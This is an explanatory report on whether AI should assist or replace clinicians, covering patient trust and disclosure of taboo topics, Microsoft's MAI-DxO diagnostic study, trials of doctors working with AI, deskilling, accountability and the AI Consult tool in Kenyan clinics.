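# Should AI assist doctors or replace them? Evidence on patients' trust and what they disclose

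## What it means for AI to assist or replace a clinician, and why disclosure matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) in health care is software that does part of the work of looking after patients, such as reading eye photographs, recording symptoms, drafting notes and suggesting diagnoses. Much of its recent growth comes from large language models, AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Clinicians (anyone trained to treat patients, including nurses and doctors) use these models, and patients also use them on their own. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one health reason.

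AI can help a clinician do the work or do it in the clinician's place. Either way, the result depends on disclosure, which is when a patient tells a clinician or a system something relevant to their health. A patient who doesn't mention one medicine may be prescribed another that reacts badly with it. The risk is greatest with taboo topics such as sex, HIV, abortion, violence and mental illness, which people avoid raising for fear of shame, judgement or punishment.

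### Roles belong to tasks

A doctor's work involves many tasks, though talk of "replacing doctors" usually treats it as one. Radiologists, for example, recognise patterns in images, but they also weigh the image against the patient's history, manage doubt and consult other clinicians. *Reconfiguring work*, a 2026 paper on radiology, describes how some people overlooked these other tasks and concluded that radiologists would soon be obsolete when software became good at recognising patterns.

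It makes more sense to split a visit into tasks: taking the history, diagnosing, deciding on treatment, prescribing and following up. AI assists with a task when it informs, checks or prepares the work and a clinician makes the decision and is accountable for it. AI replaces the clinician in a task when it does what a clinician used to do and no clinician makes the decision in the individual case.

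During an ordinary hospital visit in western China, AI can replace a clinician in one task and assist in another. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot called PreA, with 2,069 participants and 111 specialists. Such trials assign people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute differences in outcome to the intervention. Before the appointment, the patient spends about three and a half minutes answering PreA's questions. No clinician chooses those questions or hears the answers, so the AI replaces a person in history-taking. PreA then writes a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The AI assists with diagnosis here, because the specialist reads the report for about 15 seconds, sees the patient and makes the final decision. The specialist also remains responsible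 for treatment.

Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes with PreA and 4.4 without it. Patients who had used it also rated communication with the doctor as easier (3.99 against 3.44 on a five-point scale), though they knew which group they were in, and easier communication does not necessarily mean fuller disclosure. The tasks also depend on each other, because anything the patient leaves out of the chat is missing from the report, and the specialist has about three minutes to notice the omission.

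The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, a taxonomy for the codes that describe medical services in the United States, also classifies software by its output and what happens to that output. Assistive software supplies data for a clinician to interpret, augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous software reaches its own conclusions. The autonomous category includes both complementary roles and replacement. At Level I, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment that a clinician must accept or reject, so its role is still complementary. At Level III, the software starts treatment itself and continues unless a clinician intervenes, so it replaces the clinician but still has a supervisor. Level II is harder to classify because the action goes ahead unless someone cancels it in time, and a clinician who lets the alert lapse may not have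 made a decision despite having the chance.

AI's role can also change from one patient to the next. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal by the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar and the physician Eric Topol in which software could clear normal scans on its own and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. The software would then replace the radiologist for some patients and assist the radiologist for others.

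### Trust in the AI, the clinician and the institution

A patient can trust the AI's answers, the clinician who uses the AI, or the institution that holds the data without trusting the other two. Sagona, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans*, treat these as separate relationships and give an example in which they differ. In US states with restrictive abortion laws, a clinician may not feel free to discuss every option while an AI tool records the conversation. The concern is where the record goes, even if the software transcribes perfectly and the patient trusts the clinician completely.

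*Generative AI as Third Agent* (Campos, 2025) describes a patient who exchanged friendly messages with "Jennifer" at her clinic about refills, an appointment and personal matters. When she came in and asked to say hello to Jennifer, she learned that Jennifer was a chatbot. The chatbot had been helpful, so if the patient lost trust in anything, it was most likely the clinic, which had not told her.

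When AI assists a clinician, patients' trust in it seems to come largely from their trust in people. *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* reports that 86.2% of patients trusted health care institutions, while 49% had little or no familiarity with AI. They placed their trust in the doctor, and one patient wanted the software to "remain a tool that supports the physician". In the interviews in *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, good past experiences with clinicians also appeared to carry over to the technology those clinicians used. An AI that replaces the clinician can't gain trust this way, so it has to rely on its own record or on the reputation of the institution behind it.

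Trust in AI also depends on the task. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a May 2026 poll of 1,000 people, found that 62.9% would trust only a human to adjust their medicines, compared with 31.8% for dietary advice.

These figures all record what people say, which often differs from what they do. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports on a survey, conducted with Gallup, of adults who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days. About a third (34%) distrusted that information and only 4% strongly trusted its accuracy, yet 14% had skipped a visit to a provider because of what the AI told them. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) similarly found that 77% of US adults worry about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who use AI for health have uploaded their own test results, doctors'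 notes or similar records. Most of those who uploaded something (65%) were also worried about privacy. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a weak guide to what people will disclose.

### Why patients hold things back

Patients already keep a good deal from human clinicians. Levy, Scherer and colleagues surveyed 4,510 US adults online for *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (2018), using one sample with a mean age of 36 and another of people aged 50 and over. They asked about seven ordinary things, such as having a poor diet or not understanding the clinician's instructions. In the younger sample, 81% had at some point avoided telling a clinician at least one of these, compared with 61% in the older sample.

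The same surveys also asked about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) analysed these more serious topics separately. In both samples, 42% of people who had experienced abuse had hidden it from a clinician. The reasons for withholding information differ between these topics and the less serious ones. The table gives the share of withheld items for which people chose each reason, with the younger sample first.

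| Reason for withholding | Ordinary matters | Abuse, assault, depression, suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want judgement or a lecture | 82% / 64% | 66% / 53% |
| Embarrassment | 61% / 50% | 73% / 71% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 35% / 31% | 57% / 53% |
| Did not want a difficult next step | 33% / 35% | 62% / 51% |

Fear of judgement is common for both ordinary and serious subjects, but only fear of consequences increases with seriousness. When people withheld information, their reasons involved the medical record about a third of the time for ordinary matters and more than half the time for serious ones. The samples were made up of volunteers who chose their reasons after the fact, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the difference between the columns.

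For the ordinary matters, another reason people gave, in 45% and 36% of cases, was that they did not want to take up more of the clinician's time.

Patients may also withhold information because a relative is present. A patient whose mother-in-law sits in on the consultation may not mention contraception, however kind the nurse is. The closest reason in Levy and colleagues' study is fear that the clinician would tell someone in the family, which people gave for about 13% of the ordinary items. Using a chatbot does not necessarily exclude relatives either. More than a fifth of the participants in the PreA trial were care partners rather than patients.

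### Two opposed predictions

One prediction is that patients will tell a machine more than they tell a clinician, because it doesn't judge them, react visibly or have other patients waiting. Surveys of why people use chatbots give this some support, though the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of all US adults, or about half of those who use chatbots for health, use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. In the West Health survey, 18% of recent users, a much smaller group than 18% of all adults, said they had been too embarrassed to talk to a person. In KFF's survey, 36% of users said a major reason was that they were more comfortable looking things up privately. These surveys don't quite measure disclosure, since someone can ask a chatbot for the symptoms of syphilis without saying whose symptoms they are.

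The opposite prediction is that people will tell a machine less, because it neither understands them nor keeps their information private. Kikuchi and colleagues found that even among people who already use chatbots for health, only 29% would be very or extremely comfortable sharing personal health information with one, and 26% would be uncomfortable. Poor understanding is a particular problem outside the rich English-speaking countries. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (Peters, Espinoza and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of AI training data in which creators affiliated with African or South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of the material. It also cites a study in which ChatGPT's answers to health questions were significantly worse in Chinese and Hindi than in English. Someone who works up the courage to ask about abortion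 and gets a clumsy or irrelevant answer may well not ask again.

The two predictions concern different fears, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A man embarrassed about impotence mostly fears the other person's reaction, which a machine spares him. But a written log on a phone could make things worse for a woman who fears that her husband or the police will find out about an abortion. The AI's role also matters. If a chatbot prepares a report for a doctor, as PreA does, a patient who knows this is in effect telling the doctor, so some of the fear of judgement ought to return. Surveys cannot show which effect is larger. That requires experiments comparing what people tell an AI with what they tell a doctor, such as the one from Würzburg.

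### What a contact is worth

Disclosure is useful only if something good follows from it. A simple chain expresses this:

benefit of a contact = chance that the patient raises the subject × chance that the advice is right × chance that the patient acts on it

Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded. The numbers below are invented, for a patient with a taboo problem.

| Contact | Raises the subject | Advice is right | Acts on it | Benefit |
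|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Chatbot alone | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.19 |
| Chatbot that hands over to a nurse | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.32 |

People tell the chatbot about the problem twice as often as they tell the nurse, but the chatbot still does slightly worse because few people act on its advice. Small changes would reverse that order. If half of the chatbot's users acted on good advice, instead of 40%, its benefit would rise to 0.24 and pass the nurse's. The handover's benefit also depends on how many people follow up. If they did so no more often than after the chatbot alone, the benefit would be 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.22, the same as the nurse achieves without any software.

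Public health researchers count losses in much the same way. *Advances in the measurement of coverage for RMNCH and nutrition* (RMNCH is reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health) sets out a cascade that runs from contact with a service, through its quality, to whether the patient sticks to the treatment. Across 39 low- and middle-income countries, *Socioeconomic inequalities in effective service coverage* found the largest loss at the first step. On average, the share of people who reached a service was 26.7 percentage points below the share who needed it, and for family planning the gap was 42 points. Shame, distance and cost may each explain part of that gap, but the figures do not separate them.

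The last factor in the chain includes linkage to care, the step from getting information or a test to receiving a service, and there is good evidence that changing how care is organised can affect it. The evidence concerns diabetic eye disease, which carries no taboo. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a trial with 2,378 people in Tanzania. In one group, AI read the eye photograph on the spot and a health worker counselled the patient face to face. In the other, someone at a hospital read the photograph and the patient heard by phone weeks later. Of the patients who needed a specialist, 35.9% attended within eight weeks in the AI group, compared with 18.2% in the other.

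Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled six earlier studies and found that attendance was 1.89 times as high with AI-assisted screening, though results varied widely. The higher attendance need not be due to better diagnosis. In one of the six studies, from Rwanda, AI decided who needed referral in both groups, and the main difference was when patients heard the result. Attendance was 51.5% among patients told immediately and 39.6% among those told three to five days later.

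The chain leaves out at least two things. It gives wrong advice a value of zero, though patients who follow it can be harmed. If people act on bad advice as readily as on good, the invented chatbot misleads about 5 patients in 100 and the nurse about 2, partly because patients tell the chatbot about more problems. The chain also counts benefit per contact and ignores the number of contacts. In a low-resource setting, a place with few clinicians or little money for care, the alternative to the chatbot may be no contact at all, and then 0.19 is a clear gain. Where people can reach and afford a clinic, every patient who uses the chatbot instead of seeing the nurse is, on these numbers, slightly worse off.

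## Microsoft's diagnostic system and the argument for AI working alone

The evidence for letting AI replace a clinician is strongest in diagnosis. In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of its AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and makes a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, respectively.

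With gaps this wide, some physicians now argue that a doctor who checks the AI's work may do more harm than good. Whether they are right depends on how well AI performs alone and on what happens when a doctor works with it. The evidence on doctors working with AI is more mixed.

### How MAI-DxO works through a case

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, sets out the method. It used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which chooses them for difficulty and teaching value. MAI-DxO starts each case with only two or three sentences, for example that a 29-year-old woman is in hospital with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils, and that antimicrobial drugs have not helped. At each turn it can ask questions, order tests or give its one final diagnosis.

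Another language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If the published case doesn't include a result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the question wasn't useful for the diagnosis. A separate model then grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or more counts as correct, meaning that the patient's treatment would be largely the same as with a perfect answer.

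In MAI-DxO, a single language model plays five doctors who debate each step. One ranks the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after every finding, and another picks the tests that would best distinguish them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth argues for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks that the test orders are valid. The panel commits to a diagnosis when it is certain enough.

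In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong. Its testing cost $3,431. From the first round, the panel considered poisons that a patient could find in a hospital. It asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the diagnosis with a targeted test, at a total cost of $795.

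Across all the cases, the panel reduced the cost more than it improved the accuracy. In the 2025 version, o3 alone scored 78.6% at an average of $7,850 per case, and the same model inside the panel scored 81.9% at $4,735. Most of the diagnostic accuracy therefore came from a general-purpose model that patients could also use at home.

### What the simulation leaves out

In the 2025 version, 21 American and British generalists with a median of 12 years' experience scored about 20%. Nori and colleagues had told them not to use search engines, textbooks or other outside sources, which made the comparison easy to dismiss. The *Science* version also tested physicians who had references. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives physicians' scores on the hard cases as 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without, so references closed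 less than a quarter of the gap with the AI.

The physicians still worked alone, and nobody compared MAI-DxO with a team of specialists, who would normally take over cases this hard. A family doctor who fails to name a rare tumour but refers the patient to the right specialist has done the job well, yet gets no credit in this test. The emergency cases are a fairer test of ordinary practice, and on those the AI's lead fell from 47 percentage points to 33, which is still large.

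None of the 304 journal cases involves a healthy person or a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in a clinic, where most headaches have no serious cause. The simulation also stops at the diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether anyone would have received better treatment or lived longer.

For this subject, perhaps the most important thing missing from the test is a real patient. The Gatekeeper answers every specific question truthfully and in clinical language. In the hand sanitiser case, a direct question was enough to get a confession. A real patient with a drinking problem might deny it, just as many people in Levy and colleagues' surveys had hidden abuse. The scores therefore measure how well AI and doctors diagnose someone who hides nothing. The AI's lead will be smaller in practice if real patients tell a machine less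 than they tell a doctor, and could grow if they tell it more. The doctors were also at a disadvantage because they worked through a text chat and could not see a trembling hand or smell alcohol.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) says the work will begin with triage, which means sorting waiting patients by urgency.

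### Records of real patients in Boston

An earlier study from the same hospital used real records. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 model with two experienced physicians on 76 randomly selected emergency cases. News reports often call it the Harvard study of o1-preview, an early release of o1 that the paper tested on written cases. Each emergency case had three stages, and at each stage the model and the physicians saw only what the record contained by then. Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from the AI, and they could almost never tell. The table shows how often the answers were exactly right or very close.

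| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival and triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| First emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The AI's lead was largest when the least information was available. At triage, o1 was right in 51 cases and the better physician in 42. By the time patients were admitted, the difference was only two cases. Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that the two physicians were specialists in internal medicine. Doctors who work in emergency rooms every day might therefore have done better at the early stages.

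These records are much closer to practice than a journal case, but hospital staff had already talked to the patients and decided what to write down. In this report's terms, the AI replaced the doctor in diagnosis, while people still took the history.

Finding the most likely disease is also only part of emergency work. Emergency doctors mostly have to decide who is in danger, who can go home and what to do first. In a separate set of teaching cases, Brodeur and colleagues counted how many of the diagnoses a doctor must not miss appeared on each list. The o1-preview model's lists included a median of 92% of them, not significantly more than the physicians' lists.

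Other studies suggest that the early, open-ended part of the work is harder for AI than the Boston result implies. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) describes a Harvard evaluation in which models were very accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing possible diagnoses. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* reports that the best two of seven models tested on 39,375 records from a Greek hospital matched the doctors' urgency ratings only 61.7% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the doctors rather than accuracy, and the models may have been right in some of the disagreements.

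All of these results also come from older models. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the models available at the end of 2026 are much stronger. The evidence is good enough to accept that AI alone now diagnoses more accurately from written information than a generalist working alone.

### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an opinion piece by the former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel and others, which Owens (2026) summarises in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. Emanuel and his co-authors write that AI "rivals or outperforms" doctors at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic disease. They expect AI that works alone to be ready for some of these tasks by 2030, and they warn that keeping a human in the loop may lead to worse outcomes.

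The argument for AI working alone is that it makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, and fewer than a doctor who uses AI, because the doctor sometimes overrules it when it is right. Requiring a doctor's approval would therefore add mistakes, some of which could kill patients. If these claims are true, the requirement endangers patients, even though it feels reassuring.

A little arithmetic shows when a check helps. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. The doctor wrongly rejects a share *r* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

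accuracy together = *a* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Suppose a doctor changes 5% of an AI's right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30% of its wrong answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, this doctor raises accuracy to 82%. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same doctor lowers accuracy to about 92%, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers that could be changed to wrong ones. To improve accuracy, a doctor has to be more than 4 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one when the AI is right 80% of the time, and more than 19 times as likely when it is right 95% of the time.

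So a doctor can become a worse check on the AI without getting any worse at medicine. But the formula counts all errors equally. In 1,000 cases with the 95% AI, the hypothetical doctor corrects 15 errors and introduces about 48. The doctor's review still reduces total harm if each corrected error would have done more than about three times as much harm as each new one. That is possible if doctors are good at noticing dangerous advice and their own mistakes are mostly minor.

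### Trials of doctors working with AI

The best-known evidence that doctors make the AI's answers worse is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. The researchers gave 50 doctors up to six written cases. Half the doctors could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the researchers also ran GPT-4 alone. In 2025 Goh and colleagues published a similar trial on management (what to do for the patient after the diagnosis), with 92 doctors and five cases. Brodeur and colleagues reused the data from both trials, and the scores below are the medians they report.

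A third trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025), changed how the doctor and the AI worked together. In it, 70 clinicians and an AI system each assessed a case independently. The system then set out where the two agreed and disagreed, with comments on each point, before the clinician gave a final answer. The scores reported for the trial are averages.

| Trial | Doctor without AI | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
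|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 34% | 41% | 42% |
| Everett and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |

AI alone scored highest every time, which supports the argument for removing the doctor. But its lead over doctors using AI ranged from 1 to 16 points, so adding a doctor does not always lower the score by the same amount. In the 2024 trial, the doctors had no training in using GPT-4 and were free to consult or ignore it. In Everett's trial, they had to consider each disagreement with the AI, and their scores did not differ significantly from those of the AI alone.

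The 16-point gap also deserves some caution. That trial's scoring gave credit for written reasoning, such as the findings for and against each diagnosis, so a busy doctor who wrote a short answer lost points that GPT-4, which writes at length, easily earned. The trial also used only six cases, which is very few. When Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview on the same cases, it scored 97%, but its estimated lead over doctors with GPT-4 was 18.6 points, with a margin of error from −2 to 39 points.

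On the management cases, o1-preview scored 89%, more than double the 41% scored by doctors using GPT-4. GPT-4 is the older model and scored only 42% by itself, so the gap doesn't show that the doctors held the AI back. A fair test needs doctors who use o1-preview, and the paper has no such group. Models improve faster than researchers can run trials, so studies like this tend to compare the latest AI alone with doctors using an older model.

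Research outside medicine suggests the problem is general. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, as the arithmetic above would suggest. However, the experiments date from before mid-2023, and most gave people a suggestion to accept or reject without any help in judging it.

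All the medical trials in the table used written cases, so none of them measured whether having a doctor check the AI's work leads to more deaths. Trials in working clinics, such as the one of AI Consult in Kenya, usually compare clinicians with and without AI rather than having AI treat patients alone. Microsoft's planned study in Boston will compare the AI with physicians who assess the patients separately, so it won't measure the effect of a doctor's check either.

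### Rejected advice, accepted errors and lost skill

Doctors checking an AI's advice can reject good advice because it conflicts with what they already think, or accept bad advice because the AI is usually right. The low scores of doctors with GPT-4 in the 2024 trial suggest that the first mistake happened often. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested the second with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI. One group saw correct AI advice on six cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The first group scored 85% on average, and the second scored 73%.

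It is hard to fix both problems at once. Telling doctors to trust the AI more will make them reject good advice less often but let more errors through, and telling them to be sceptical will do the reverse. To fix both, doctors need to tell good advice from bad in each case, which takes skill that they may lose if they rely on AI.

The main evidence for such a loss comes from Poland. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that introduced AI to spot growths in the bowel. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and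 in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

A drop of 6 percentage points is large, and if it reflects lost skill, it happened remarkably fast. But the examinations weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, and other things may have changed between them. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is also below the earlier rate without it. Since AI normally helps doctors find more adenomas, this suggests that the later patients had fewer of them or that the doctors were busier. Lost skill could reasonably explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it.

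People on both sides use skill loss as an argument. Emanuel and his co-authors see it as another reason to let AI work alone, since human checks on it will get weaker. Others conclude that doctors should regularly practise without AI. The surgeon Nabil Chehade, quoted in Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), doubts that skill loss matters much. He once worried that surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic operations would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but better technology later made that less necessary. His example applies only where the technology is available, and a clinic whose power or internet connection fails every week needs clinicians who can manage without it.

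### Who answers for the decision

Physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman gave a different reply in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) sets out their reasons for keeping doctors in charge of care. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should take, and there is often no correct answer to look up. Many patients have several illnesses at once, or goals that differ from what a clinical trial measured. Good doctors therefore often depart from the textbook, and the two physicians argue that "someone must answer for that deviation."

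Part of this reply gets weaker as AI improves, because an AI can also ask patients about their other illnesses, their money and their hopes, and adjust its advice. On the management cases, which 25 expert physicians had helped to develop and score, o1-preview got 89% and doctors with ordinary references got 34%. Those cases measure agreement with experts rather than with a patient's own wishes, but they show that many management questions have better and worse answers. When a choice depends on values, it belongs more to the patient than to the doctor. A man deciding whether to risk impotence for a better chance of surviving prostate cancer needs clear information and time to think, and AI might give him more of both.

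Parsons and Rodman also argue that a clinician who will have to answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". Researchers could test this claim. Having something to lose can make doctors careful, but it can also lead them to order needless tests to protect themselves from lawsuits. If AI keeps making fewer serious mistakes than doctors, its lack of a personal stake will matter less to patients.

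However accurate AI becomes, someone will still need to answer for its mistakes. An AI that is right 99% of the time is wrong about 10,000 people in a million, and each of them is owed an explanation and perhaps compensation. But a doctor need not decide every case, because a hospital or a software company could answer for the AI's decisions, much as a drug company answers for a faulty medicine. Owens reports that the law has largely not settled who is liable for AI errors. That uncertainty is a strong reason to keep a doctor responsible, though better law could remove it.

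Their argument also counts against a common form of human oversight. Parsons and Rodman think owning a decision requires a stake in the result and real reasoning about the case. A doctor who approves a hundred AI prescriptions an hour has the stake but can't do the reasoning. The patient then gets neither a useful check nor the speed and low cost of AI alone, and the doctor takes the blame. Doctors would do better to spend their time on cases where the AI is unsure or a mistake would be dangerous, and on patients who want to talk a decision through.

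The American Medical Association (AMA) goes further than Parsons and Rodman. In its framework of August 2026, written with the Digital Medicine Society, the AMA accepts that individual tasks will change but insists that doctors remain central to care. It lists their lasting duties as human connection, clinical judgement and responsible use of the technology. When Owens put the *JAMA* argument to the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, he replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine. That is a weak defence, because the profession could say the same of any task once software does it well. Whyte also doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may well be right, but surveys and experiments are better evidence of what patients want than the opinion of a doctors' association.

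The AMA also has an interest in the answer. It represents people whose income and standing depend on work that AI may take over, and it maintains the codes that American doctors use to bill for that work. Microsoft has the opposite interest because it has a product to promote, although Medical Economics reports that the company describes MAI-DxO as an aid to physicians rather than a replacement. Other people's views in this debate are harder to explain by self-interest. Emanuel is a doctor, and Rodman, who wants doctors to keep responsibility for decisions, was one of the senior researchers on the study in which o1 outperformed doctors.

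## AI Consult in Kenya: a tool that checks clinicians' work

AI Consult, a tool used in the clinics of the Kenyan company Penda Health, looks for mistakes in clinicians' work and leaves the decisions to them. Researchers have tested it in two large studies with real patients. In the first, clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors. In the second, a randomised trial, researchers could not show that patients did better with it.

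Penda runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, mostly in low- and middle-income areas. Most patients see a clinical officer, a licensed health worker who is not a doctor but diagnoses and treats patients. AI Consult runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, a joint study by Penda and OpenAI.

### How the tool works

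The clinical officer types notes into the patient's electronic record as usual. Each time they finish a section, such as the main complaint, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o without the patient's name. The model also receives a summary of Kenyan guidelines and examples of what counts as serious. The answer comes back in under three seconds on average, as one of three signals:

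- A green tick means that the AI found no problem.
- A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the clinical officer can open or ignore.
- A red pop-up means a possible danger to the patient, and the clinical officer must acknowledge it before continuing.

Even after a red alert, the clinical officer can keep the original plan, so the AI's role is complementary.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. AI Consult displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

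Penda first tried running the check when the patient left the room for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinical officer had often explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was uncomfortable. Checking each section as the clinician finishes it makes such reversals less likely.

### Why clinicians made little use of the first version

The first version, from February 2024, worked only when a clinician clicked a button to ask for advice. Clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*). Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in that time, but most visits still went unchecked.

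In interviews, some clinicians said they asked for advice only when a case seemed difficult. That is a serious weakness in a safety check, because a clinician who is confident and wrong won't ask. Slow internet and advice that didn't fit Kenya also put people off. The AI sometimes recommended medicines that clinicians couldn't get there, and it mistook a local cough syrup for an antibiotic. Seven staff described early doubts and fears, including that the tool would replace them, though training and support from colleagues helped.

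In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which a clinician had used the button to ask the AI for advice. In 62% of these visits, the clinician changed nothing in response. The physicians judged that 115 of the AI's answers (7.8%) contained harmful advice, and in 67 of those cases (58%) at least some of it reached the final notes. The clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient in 547 visits, and the AI's advice led the clinician to reduce or remove that risk in only 118 of them (22%).

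A later audit of the most serious cases found that the AI had mostly failed to correct a mistake, for example by endorsing a treatment already in the notes. A clinician can follow bad advice of this kind by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually means changing the plan. This may explain why clinicians seemed to prefer bad advice to good.

Penda therefore rebuilt the tool to run automatically. Both of the larger studies tested this second version.

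### Fewer errors in the records

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits. The table shows Korom and colleagues' results from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

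| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

These are relative reductions. Together with the last column, they imply that raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without AI Consult and 49% with it, and a diagnostic error in about 35% without it and 29% with it.

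Penda's efforts to get clinicians to act on the alerts contributed to this result. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left about as many problems uncorrected as clinicians who couldn't, and treatment errors fell by only an estimated 4%, which could easily be chance. Penda then coached clinicians, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how often they left a red alert unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool, compared with 40% for those without it. A clinic that installs the software without this effort would probably see less benefit.

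Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while the share for other clinicians hardly changed. This is the opposite of the skill loss that researchers suspected among Polish endoscopists. However, nobody took the tool away to test whether the improvement lasted, and some clinicians may have just learned what to write in the notes to avoid a red result.

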